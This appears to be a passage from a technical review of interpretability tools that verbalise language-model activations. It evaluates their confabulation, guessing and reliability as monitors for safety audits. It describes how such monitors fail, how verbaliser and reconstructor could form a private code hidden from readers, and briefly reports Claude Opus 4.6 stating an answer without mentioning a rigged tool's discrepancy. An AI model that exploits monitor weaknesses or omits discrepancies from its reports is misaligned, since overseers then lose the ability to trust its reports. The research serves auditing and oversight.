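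Substituting an activation from another prompt exposes the collapsed verbaliser but not the guessing one, whose answer changes from Pakistan to Norway when the name changes. The only control that detects guessing is in the last row of the table, where the guessing verbaliser gives the same answer for two target models that encode different beliefs about the same man.

The other model should be a differently trained copy of the target, because verbalisers read unrelated models badly. Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser built on Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, to read activations from Meta's Llama 3.1. It scored 0–20% on six tasks, while a verbaliser built on Llama itself scored 41–84%. They acknowledge that better training might have closed the gap.

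Real verbalisers seldom output "can't tell", so the investigator has to compare how often an answer appears with and without the activation. If "Pakistan" appears in nine of ten samples with the activation and in eight of ten without it, the activation contributed little to that answer. The answer may still be correct, but the description isn't much evidence for it.

The question can supply content too. One of Li and colleagues' source texts mentioned the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When they asked a trained verbaliser for the official currency and added that it "must be the Shekel", its output confirmed the shekel. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, the output corrected the suggestion to the New Zealand dollar. Neutral rewording also reduced the trained verbaliser's accuracy, by an average of 4.4 percentage points across four paraphrases of each question.

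Questions with two possible answers allow a neater correction. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked an activation oracle whether a target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They asked with the options in both orders and compared the oracle's logits (its raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) for the two words. Suppose the activation favours "evaluation" by *s*, the oracle favours that word by *w* whatever the activation, and it favours the option named last by *b*. The logit for "evaluation" then exceeds the logit for "deployment" by *s* + *w* − *b* when "evaluation" is named first and by *s* + *w* + *b* when it is named last. Averaging the two gives *s* + *w*, which removes the order effect but leaves the preference for the word. The investigator can estimate *w* by running the oracle on the average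 activation, then subtract it.

### When the source text is enough

The text-only baseline replaces the verbaliser with an ordinary language model that receives the source text and the question, but no activation. If this model answers as well as the verbaliser, the questions can't show that the verbaliser learned anything about the target model beyond the text the target model was reading.

Li and colleagues ran this baseline on six tasks that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. The tasks ask for a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport or playing position, a product's manufacturer and a star's constellation. The source text mentions the country, athlete or product, and the answer is general knowledge. Li and colleagues tested untrained patching, as in Patchscopes, and a verbaliser trained on LatentQA's questions and answers. In each test, the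 target, the verbaliser and the text-only model were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

These are averages over the six tasks. The trained Llama verbaliser did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes (84% against 76% for the sport, and 66% against 59% for the position) but worse on the origin of dishes (45% against 58%). The scoring favoured Patchscopes, since the researchers patched each activation into every layer of the verbaliser in turn and counted it as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. Patchscopes was also unstable. Rerunning the Llama tests in a different order on the hardware raised its average from 38% to 49%.

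The trained verbaliser never saw the source text, so it must have got the name of the country or athlete from the activations, despite the tie at 64%. But the tie doesn't show where "dollar" came from. The target model may have retrieved the currency while reading, or the verbaliser may have known it already, and on these tasks both routes lead to the same answer.

For a fair baseline, the text-only model should see the source text only up to the token that the activation came from, because later text could reveal information that the activation can't contain. The model should also be about as capable as the verbaliser and be allowed enough tokens to answer. Li and colleagues considered only the first 20 tokens of each output, which they note put the wordier text-only model at a disadvantage.

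### Recovering the text and answering from it

A verbaliser may work by text inversion, recovering the source text from the activations and then answering as any reader of that text would. Li and colleagues tested whether activations hold enough information for this. They trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15 of Llama. Given the activations of every token, the inverter reproduced unfamiliar texts nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences.

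Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It kept the sentence's form but lost the details, much as confabulating verbalisers do. For example, it reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

The researchers then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same six kinds of question. It averaged 64% with the texts rebuilt from every token, the same as the trained verbaliser. With the texts rebuilt from a single token, it averaged about 30%, against 38% for Patchscopes. Text inversion could therefore account for all of the trained verbaliser's average score and most of Patchscopes', though the experiment doesn't show that either method works this way.

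Whether text inversion is a problem depends on the claim. Recovering the text is a good way to test what an activation retains of it, such as whether the activation at the last full stop still holds Priya Nair's name. It is also a good way to check whether a verbaliser invents details.

An oracle's ability to recover the text from an activation becomes a confound when its description makes a claim about the target model's own processing, such as that the model is unsure of its answer, suspects it is being tested, or knows something it hasn't said. Someone who had read only the text could often guess the same thing. If a model's working has just mentioned modular arithmetic and the model then writes "Wait", a reader might guess that it doubts the modular arithmetic. An oracle that reports this doubt may have read it in the activation, or may have recovered only the words and guessed the doubt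 from them.

To tell reading from guessing, an investigator needs cases where the text is the same but the target model's state differs. One way to create such cases is to change the information stored in the model.

### Whose knowledge comes out

To separate reading from guessing, Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. In the original version, the details fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns the details at random. The fantasy version uses invented words, so a typical person comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The verbalisers had no training on any of these texts.

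The trained Llama verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time on the original version but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version, where it scored no more than 8% on any of the six questions. This suggests that the 72% did not come from reading the activations. On the fantasy version, both verbalisers scored zero on every question, although the target model could recall between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the question. The pattern was the same for Ministral, where the country was right 100% of the time on the original version, 1% on the shuffled version and 0% on the fantasy version.

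Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled version, with 24% for the favourite sport and 27% for the board game, but some of its correct answers may have been guesses. It had one attempt per layer, and there are few popular sports to choose from. When the researchers gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any activations, it scored 19% on both questions.

They also marked the answers about the shuffled target model against the original, stereotypical details. The trained verbaliser's score for the country rose from 3% to 94%, because it was answering "Pakistan" for a model that had learned "France", as the guessing verbaliser in the table does.

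The verbaliser could also have produced that result by reading the activation. The shuffled target model began as an ordinary Llama, which presumably associated the name with Pakistan before it was retrained, and the old association might still have been in the activation. The zeros on the fantasy version may have occurred because the target model, given only "My name is" and an unfamiliar name, did not retrieve that person's favourite drink.

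A further experiment avoids both difficulties by reversing the roles. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the fantasy facts and took activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. The trained verbaliser scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question, and Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%. None of these correct answers could have come from the target model, though some may have been lucky guesses, because this version had at most ten possible answers to each question.

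The two methods averaged 27% and 37% when the target model had not learned the facts, and 24% and 35% when it had, so whether the model had learned them made no visible difference. On activations from the model that had learned the facts, a linear probe averaged 25% for people left out of the probe's training. Guessing among ten equally common answers would average 10%, so the activations probably contained some of the facts.

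Li and colleagues conclude that a verbaliser may need to share the target model's knowledge to describe it. This is well supported for untrained patching and LatentQA-trained verbalisers on 8-billion-parameter models, the tools they tested. It may not hold for activation oracles, which have broader training, or for NLAs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* notes that Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that was absent from the text.

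The best evidence that verbalisers read more than the input text comes from the tests with secret words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for most of the models tested, the positions that revealed the secret word most reliably came before the user's message. Text inversion could recover only the fixed template there, so the verbaliser must have picked up something that fine-tuning had changed. However, its task was easier than that of Li and colleagues' verbalisers. It only had to name a familiar word, such as "moon", that dominated the target model's training, while favourite foods were a small part of what Li and colleagues' target models learned.

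### Activation oracles on safety tasks

Questions about a model's own processing matter most for safety, but early attempts to answer them went poorly. In 2026 Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to Torrielli's account of the work, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

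One of their experiments shows why the no-activation run is useful. Qwen3 often withholds facts about politically sensitive subjects in China, and the researchers asked the oracle what the target model was withholding. The oracle gave informative answers, but it stated the censored facts even more readily when it received no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen3 and so had learned the same facts, and its training as an oracle had apparently made it less likely to withhold them. An ordinary Qwen3 that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts.

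Another experiment kept the text the same while changing the model's situation. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one missing a necessary fact. They collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's answers to both problems in a pair. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same verdict in both cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

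They also asked the oracle why Qwen3 changed course at about 2,300 points in the middle of its reasoning. Roughly 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. In a smaller test, they edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen3 changed course for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the probed point identical. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

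Some results were positive. When the researchers steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change that a language model reading the output did not. Given four options for why the model was changing course, the oracle's answer was correct 66% of the time, against 47% for a model that was given only the probed tokens. That test had 15 questions, so the difference was about three answers.

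The researchers also attached caveats to some of the failures. On arithmetic problems, the oracle kept answering 10 and 12 whatever the true answer, but the right number might still have ranked high among its alternatives, which they didn't check. In a test of whether the model was deferring to a user's stated preference, the linear probe that beat the oracle was scored on its own training data.

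Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) respond to these complaints in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their co-authors include Karvonen and Nanda, so the paper is more a continuation than a rebuttal. They describe hallucination and vagueness as real faults of current oracles and say text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They retrained the oracles on different data, which improved capability marginally, and released AObench, which they call the first comprehensive evaluation suite for these tools.

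AObench collects tasks that a good oracle should be able to do. Several are based on the failures above, including the missing facts, the changes of course and the arithmetic answers. Other tasks ask the oracle to predict which answer the target model would give to an exam question if interrupted partway through its reasoning, or check whether the oracle mistakes the subject of the text. To measure activation sensitivity, AObench gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. This makes the fixed-text control a routine part of the evaluation. Language models assign some of the scores, and the developers warn that the vagueness score in particular needs checking by hand.

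They also found that some of the earlier failures had come from the scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a model was deferring to the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. They then scored it by comparing its logits for "Yes" and "No", which gave an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. The oracle's mean score on the changes of course also rose with more activations, from 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation to 2.10 with fifty, by which point it beat a model of the same size reading the full text.

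This partly restores the case for the oracles. The bias towards "No" can't fully explain their weak results, because Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also computed an AUC for their test of deference and got only 0.60. An AUC of 0.83 doesn't rule out text inversion either, since the user's preference is in the prompt and the activations may carry it forward. The comparison with the full-text reader on changes of course is more persuasive, because that model had the words and still did worse, though the margin was narrow and both scores were low.

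### Words that turn up for the wrong model

A verbaliser can name the right word even when the text contains no clues to it, because it names that word often. This happened with "book" in the tests on activation differences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports false positive rates for two NLA verbalisers, before and after extra training that rewarded them for naming the secret word.

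| Verbaliser | Word | Mention rate on models with a different secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | "book" | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | "leaf" | About 5% on every model in the test set |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | "snow" | Up to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | Most other words | Below 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, before | "blue" and "flag", confused with each other | 6.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, after | All words tested | 1% or less |

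The figure for "book" isn't directly comparable with the others, because it counts a hit if any of four sampled descriptions contains the word, whereas the tests of the extra training used a single description. If the four samples are independent for a given vector, the rate per description could be anywhere from 12%, if the chance is the same for every vector, to 40%, if the word always appears for some vectors and never for the rest.

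These rates determine how much weight a mention deserves. Suppose twenty candidate models are equally likely. Even if "book" always appeared for the right model, its 40% rate elsewhere would make it only 2.5 times as likely there, and seeing it would raise the probability of the "book" model from 5% to about 12%. After the extra training, the Qwen verbaliser named the secret words of unfamiliar models 35.8% of the time on average. A word with that hit rate and a 2% rate elsewhere is about 18 times as likely under the right model. Seeing it would raise the probability from 5% to almost 50%, even though the verbaliser usually misses the word.

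An auditor usually has one suspect model and no list of candidates, so they can't measure false positive rates directly. The researchers recommend comparing the suspect model's descriptions with those of other fine-tuned models before interpreting them. This works only if the other models had similar training, since an unusual training format could itself make certain words appear in the descriptions.

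The same researchers controlled for association in a test of word arithmetic. They added the activations for "Greece" and "Baghdad", for example, subtracted the one for "Athens", and checked whether descriptions of the result mentioned "Iraq". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the target word. But a description of "Baghdad" alone might well mention Iraq, so they repeated the count using only the analogies where descriptions of that single word never contained the target. The rate was still 77% to 82%.

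Those rates are for activations taken at the word itself. The control made a much bigger difference for one model, Gemma-3-12B, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a few tokens later. Its verbaliser named the target in 73.5% of all cases there, but in only 39.8% of those where the single word had never evoked it. Without the control, the verbaliser would have seemed to work almost equally well at the two positions.

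## Checking a description claim by claim

A verbaliser that passes the controls has read something from the activation, but it may have made up much of its description. An investigator can measure how much by splitting the description into claims and comparing each one with the source text. The check needs only the two texts and a careful reader, usually another language model. It doesn't require access to the activations or model weights.

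### Extracting and labelling the claims

Lek and colleagues adapted their version of the check from FActScore and VeriScore, two methods for fact-checking long answers by language models. The judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the description and the source text up to the token that the activation came from. It splits the description into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false as a whole. For example, "Priya Nair hosted a theatre awards night in Bristol" contains at least three claims: that Nair hosted an event, that the event was a theatre awards night, and that it took place in Bristol.

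The judge then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Claims that the source text reasonably implies count as supported. To label a claim supported or contradicted, the judge has to quote the source text that proves it. A fourth label, "not assessed", covers predictions about the text to come and claims about the target model's hidden computation. Lek and colleagues exclude these from the scores.

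The labels give two confabulation rates. The first is the assertion risk:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

The second, confabulated token coverage, is the share of the description's tokens in contradicted or unsupported claims. A token in two such claims counts once.

For example, the source text for the description with the invented surnames reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", and Lek and colleagues' judge marked the names in the description as contradicted. The other rows of the table show the same rules applied to the rest of the excerpt.

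| Part of the description | Claim | Label | Proof from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The final clause", followed by a supposed quotation about a real name | The text ends by giving a man's real name | Supported | "his real name is" |
| "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" | He is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted | "his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell" |
| "his real last name is Scott Gellell" | He is Scott Gellell | Contradicted | The same words |
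| "he's actual full name is Tracy Ellzell" | He is Tracy Ellzell | Contradicted | The same words |
| "requires a period or continuation" | A full stop or more text comes next | Not assessed | None |

Three of the four assessed claims are bad, so the assertion risk is 75%. They take up 21 of the excerpt's 29 words, or 72%. The assertion risk depends heavily on how the judge splits the text. It would be 100% if the judge didn't count the opening words as a claim, and 50% if the judge treated the three names as one claim. The share of words would stay at 72% in both cases, but would drop to 21% if the judge marked only the names. It therefore makes sense to report both rates, and to compare verbalisers only when the same judge has scored them with the same prompt.

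A reader without the source text could have spotted part of the problem, because one man can't have three different real names. Lek and colleagues use a separate judge, which is given only the description, to find such defects. It flagged the incompatible names as a failure of coherence, though using one name throughout would not have made that name correct.

### Scores for the released NLAs

Anthropic has released NLAs for four open models. Lek and colleagues used these NLAs to describe the last-token activation of each of 1,344 short texts, 112 for each of twelve classification tasks. Each description could be up to 150 tokens long. To measure how informative the descriptions were, they also had a judge answer the classification questions from the description alone. In a test on 500 documents, the judge used the description to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

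| Target model | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Classification accuracy | Continuation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Even for the best of these NLAs, the source supported fewer than a quarter of the assessed claims. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models with Anthropic's recipe, the assertion risk was between 78% and 84%, so the problem isn't limited to the released versions.

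Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, reached a similar result with a different scoring method. They trained their own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim from 0 to 1. They told it to be lenient about partial credit and to skip any claim it couldn't decide. On 1,000 texts that the NLA hadn't seen in training, the finished NLA's claims scored 7.6%.

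The short source texts may have raised Lek and colleagues' rates. The sentence about Jonn Hart has twelve words, which can support only so much of a 150-token description. An investigator working with long documents should measure the rate on those documents rather than use a figure from the table.

### How a mostly false description can be informative

Descriptions can contain many false claims and still yield high classification accuracy. The assertion risk is the share of all claims that are false, whereas a judge can often answer a classification question from a single correct claim. The questions in the twelve tasks covered properties such as topic, sentiment, tense, language and the form of pronouns. If nine out of ten claims are false but the tenth gives the right topic, the assertion risk is 90% and the judge can still answer the topic question correctly.

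False claims can also help the judge. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it correctly suggests that the source text names a person, and the "his" before it matches a pronoun in the source. A description can also identify its activation despite false details. In Denamganaï's tests, the reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 for 94.9% of descriptions with an altered claim and 95.0% of the originals.

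The classification accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the tasks offered between 2 and 14 options and a judge that learned nothing from the description would still guess some of them correctly. Guessing explains little of the score on the continuation test, where chance is 10%, but a judge might be able to pick the right continuation from the topic alone if the wrong candidates came from unrelated documents.

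Specifics may go wrong partly because of the activation itself. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained linear probes on the activations that the released Qwen NLA describes. After correction for chance, the probes recovered the gist of a text with about 18% accuracy and specific facts with only about 6%. If the verbaliser can detect that a text gives someone's real name but can't recover the name, and has learned to write detailed descriptions, it is likely to make up a name. Dingeto concludes that the specifics are largely absent from the activation. That may be too strong, because the target model's output layer did respond to them when predicting the next token, so they could be present in a form that is hard for a probe to read.

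### Themes, names and quotations

In their May 2026 study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at which claims tend to be false. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on texts resembling its pretraining data, and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge how specific and accurate each one was. For a text about Korean historical records, one claim about the theme was that the content "concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", and one claim about an entity was that the text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong. The most specific claims concerned details, such as supposed quotations.

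Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details.

Most of the false claims were still related to the source text. The description of the Korean text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, although the text did not. That title is a natural guess for anyone who knows that the subject is Joseon records. The smaller Qwen NLA that Zhang and Turner trained made similar errors. Given a passage about strength training that broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", it described "rehabilitation marketing" and equipment for elderly people with disabilities. The general subject and the unfinished word were right, but nearly everything else was invented.

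Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether repetition is a sign of accuracy. They generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text, then took each claim from the final description and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

### Reading rules

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims. One way is to replace each specific detail with its category. "Jungjong" becomes "a figure from Korean history", and "Daniel Marsh hosted the awards" becomes "somebody hosted the awards". This keeps the part the verbaliser is most likely to have read from the activation and drops the part it is most likely to have made up.

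The rule is limited because more than a third of the thematic claims still lacked support, and the 64% success rate comes from one NLA for one large model. Only 7.4% of the assessed claims from the released Qwen NLA had support. If 64% of its thematic claims were supported, they could make up at most about 12% of the total, since 7.4% divided by 0.64 is 11.6%. Either the Qwen NLA makes few claims about themes or it gets them wrong more often than the Opus one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and judges, but it is a good reason not to assume the 64% rate applies to another verbaliser.

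Quoted words in a description deserve no more trust than the rest of it. The description of the carrot verse, for example, includes an invented line about a white jacket. But quotations are easy to check, because anyone with the source can search for the words.

Repetition should raise a reader's confidence in a claim, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that 28% of claims about entities are true, and that true ones recur half the time and false ones a quarter of the time. (The two recurrence rates are invented for the example.) The probability that a recurring claim is true is then

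0.28 × 0.5 / (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.25) = 0.44

So the claim would still be more likely false than true. The ten descriptions are also not independent, because activations at neighbouring tokens share much of their content and the same verbaliser describes them all. One misreading can easily appear several times. A verbaliser may also overuse certain words, such as the "book" that turned up for many unrelated models, and those will recur whatever the text. Before relying on a repeated claim, an investigator should check how often it appears in descriptions of other texts.

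### Errors by the judge

The judge can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their judge was generally reliable but miscategorised some claims, and Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation.

Requiring a judge to quote the source prevents some errors. The judge can invent a quotation, but a simple program can catch it. *VERDI* (2026), which describes a way to estimate how confident a language-model judge should be, extracts the quoted passages from the judge's analysis and looks for each one in the source document. It accepts a match if at least 80% of the tokens overlap. That is too loose for names, because a ten-word quotation could pass with both the first name and the surname wrong, so exact matching is safer when someone's identity is in dispute. Even an exact match proves only that the words are in the source, so a person should read a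 sample of the quotations to check whether they bear on the claims.

The label "unsupported" cannot be checked against a quote, because it means that the judge found no evidence. A careless judge will find less evidence than a careful one, especially in a long source text, where a supporting sentence is easy to miss.

Research on image captions gives some idea of how often judges err. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) compared three language models with human annotators on 347 judgments about whether a caption supported, contradicted or left out a given point. The models' agreement with the human majority was 0.89 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed with each other at 0.94. All three models found contradictions the hardest label. In Lek and colleagues' scheme, mistaking a contradicted claim for an unsupported one doesn't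 change the assertion risk, because both count as bad. However, judges may do worse on NLA descriptions, which are often fragmentary and garbled, than on captions written in ordinary prose.

It is possible to work out how bad a judge would have to be to explain the scores. Let *b* be the true share of bad claims, *m* the share of bad claims that the judge passes, and *f* the share of good claims that it wrongly rejects. The measured rate *r* is then

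r = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

which gives b = (r − f) / (1 − m − f). For Gemma-3-27B, *r* is 76.3%. If the judge rejected 30% of the good claims and caught all the bad ones, the true rate would be 66%. For the true rate to be as low as 50%, the judge would have to reject more than half of the good claims. Ordinary judge error therefore can't rescue these descriptions, although it could easily account for a difference of a few points between two NLAs.

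An investigator can estimate *f* directly by giving the judge descriptions known to be true, such as summaries that a person wrote with the source text at hand. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* includes a similar control, in which the judge compared detailed human captions with points drawn from those same captions and reported contradictions at most 0.2% of the time. The investigator can estimate *m* by changing a name or a number in some of the true summaries and counting how many changes the judge misses.

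### Claims that the source text cannot settle

A more basic objection to the method would remain even with a perfect judge. The source text shows the target model's input, but the description is supposed to report what the activation contains, and the two can differ. The target model may infer something the text doesn't say, predict something that hasn't appeared yet, or misinterpret a sentence. A verbaliser that accurately reported any of these would score poorly.

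The early references to Russian in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations are the clearest known case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbaliser inventing nationalities would probably have named some of those too. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian. None of this evidence came from checking the claims against the text.

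Lek and colleagues leave predictions out of the scores, but this solves only part of the problem because a verbaliser doesn't always phrase predictions as predictions. The description of the carrot verse mentioned the planned rabbit as though it were already in the verse, so a judge that took the wording literally would call the claim unsupported.

Even when the source text supports a claim, the verbaliser may have guessed it rather than read it from the activation. Source support is therefore evidence about whether the claim is true of the text, but only indirect evidence about what the activation contains. Zhang and Turner call claims "plausible" rather than "true" because they have no ground truth about the underlying computation, and "true" might suggest that they do.

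Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of truth a description might express: truths about the input, truths that the activation settles, and truths about everything the model did while processing the text, including what it planned or intended. An activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of a model that could have produced that activation. Checking a description against the source text can settle only its claims about the input.

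| Claim | Does the source text settle it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about Korean history | Yes | None needed |
| The text mentions Jungjong | Yes | None needed |
| A full stop comes next | No | The actual continuation |
| The model is about to refuse | No | The model's reply |
| The user is a native Russian speaker | Only if the text says or implies it | Edited prompts, and counts of other languages |
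| The model worked out its answer before using a tool | No | Experiments on the model's internals |

Claims about what the model is about to do are fairly easy to test, because they can be compared with what it does next. Lek and colleagues had a judge read descriptions of activations from the start of 248 replies and predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. For the four released NLAs, the judge scored between 65% and 84% on macro-F1, a measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight. However, a correct prediction doesn't establish why the model behaved as it did.

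The last row of the table comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The transcript fits this account, but also others, such as the model redoing the arithmetic after seeing the tool's output. To check, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and that it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

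A linear probe can sometimes check a claim against the activation instead of the text. Dingeto tried this with artificial texts whose contents were known exactly, flagging a claim whenever a probe contradicted it with high confidence. Every flag was correct, but the probes' confidence was seldom high enough, so they caught only 27 of a possible 733. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe for whether a word had appeared in the text ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.82. Probes also need labelled training examples, so they work only for claims that someone anticipated.

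The error rate for claims about reasoning could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text. Denamganaï regards claims about the text as the easier case, since the activation demonstrably carries some of the text's details, and argues that a verbaliser that fails on them provides no evidence that it will succeed elsewhere. But Denamganaï also allows that a model might encode its intentions more distinctly than the details of its input, in which case descriptions of intentions could be more accurate. An assertion risk of 76% is a good reason to demand separate evidence for a claim about reasoning, but it doesn't mean that the claim has a 76% chance of being false.

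## What accurate reconstruction does and does not show

Source texts can't settle claims about a model's plans or reasons, and probes work only for claims that somebody anticipated. NLAs provide another check, which applies to any description. The reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, and the investigator measures how far that vector is from the real activation. This check needs no labels and tests the description against the activation itself. NLA training rewards descriptions by the same measure, so it doesn't directly encourage any quality that the measure misses.

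### The case for reconstruction

The reconstructor never sees the activation, so if the vector it returns is close to the original, the text must have carried information about that activation. This rules out template collapse. When descriptions don't depend on the activation, the best a reconstructor can do is return the average activation every time, which gives an FVE of 0. The scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude NLAs are therefore good evidence that their descriptions depend on the activation.

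The argument about truth is less secure. A false claim should lead the reconstructor towards the wrong vector and so raise the error, while a true claim should lower it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time from a description and measuring the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the source text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy on individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a "weak per-claim verifier".

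The result for related claims suggests that a false statement can help the reconstructor. For example, the invented reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* correctly implies that the text is about Korean royal records, and a reconstructor can use that information even if the title doesn't appear in the text. Dingeto therefore asks both whether each claim is true of the activation and whether it is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction gets worse without it.

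### Testing for a private code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that no human reader would understand. For example, the word "moreover" might stand for recipes. A reader could not detect this from the score. In early runs without the initial fine-tuning on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalisers' output degenerate into garbled text while the FVE went up.

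Researchers looked for a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the order of the snippets and translating them into French, all of which kept the meaning. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Translation would have destroyed a code that relied on particular English words.

Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers expected both drops because both rewrites remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the drop after removing them suggests that some false claims had been improving the reconstruction, unless the rewrite also removed true ones.

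Denamganaï expected to find a private code in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B but found little sign of one. An outside model reworded the descriptions of 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured the angle by which each change in wording moved the rebuilt vector, as a fraction of the angle between that vector and one rebuilt from a different conversation's description. The median shift from rewording was 2.1%. Shuffling all the words moved the vector by 15.2%, though that could simply be because shuffled English loses much of its meaning.

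Some doubt remains because about 5% of the rewordings worsened reconstruction by more than 25%, even though a judge model had found their meaning unchanged. Nothing in the text showed which rewordings would do this. The outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share tendencies with the verbaliser. As a further check, Dingeto scores descriptions with both the original reconstructor and one that wasn't trained with the verbaliser. Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbaliser, though the drop in performance was equivalent to losing roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

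The reconstructor seems to respond mostly to what the words in a description mean in ordinary English. This makes the descriptions readable, but they can still be false.

### False descriptions with good scores

Suppose a verbaliser describes every recipe as a tax form and vice versa. The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and activations, so it can learn to turn "tax form" into the activation of a recipe. Every description would be false, yet the FVE could be as high as with the correct labels. Paraphrasing the descriptions, even in French, wouldn't expose the problem, because the reconstructor would still turn the French for "tax form" into the activation of a recipe.

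Real training starts from language models already trained to use "tax form" in its ordinary sense, which should make such a swap less likely. Zhang and Turner tested how accurately activations could still be reconstructed from false descriptions. For one NLA, they replaced the usual starting summaries with false ones. They asked Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write "nonsense that's related to the features but 100% false". For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, which are Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. The rest of the training matched that of an ordinary NLA for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

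| Starting descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Claim accuracy before | Claim accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The ordinary summaries gave a large advantage at first, so accurate text was easier for the reconstructor to use. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of it, even though the second NLA's descriptions remained almost entirely false. The final scores differ by 0.02, although one NLA's claims are about ten times as accurate as the other's.

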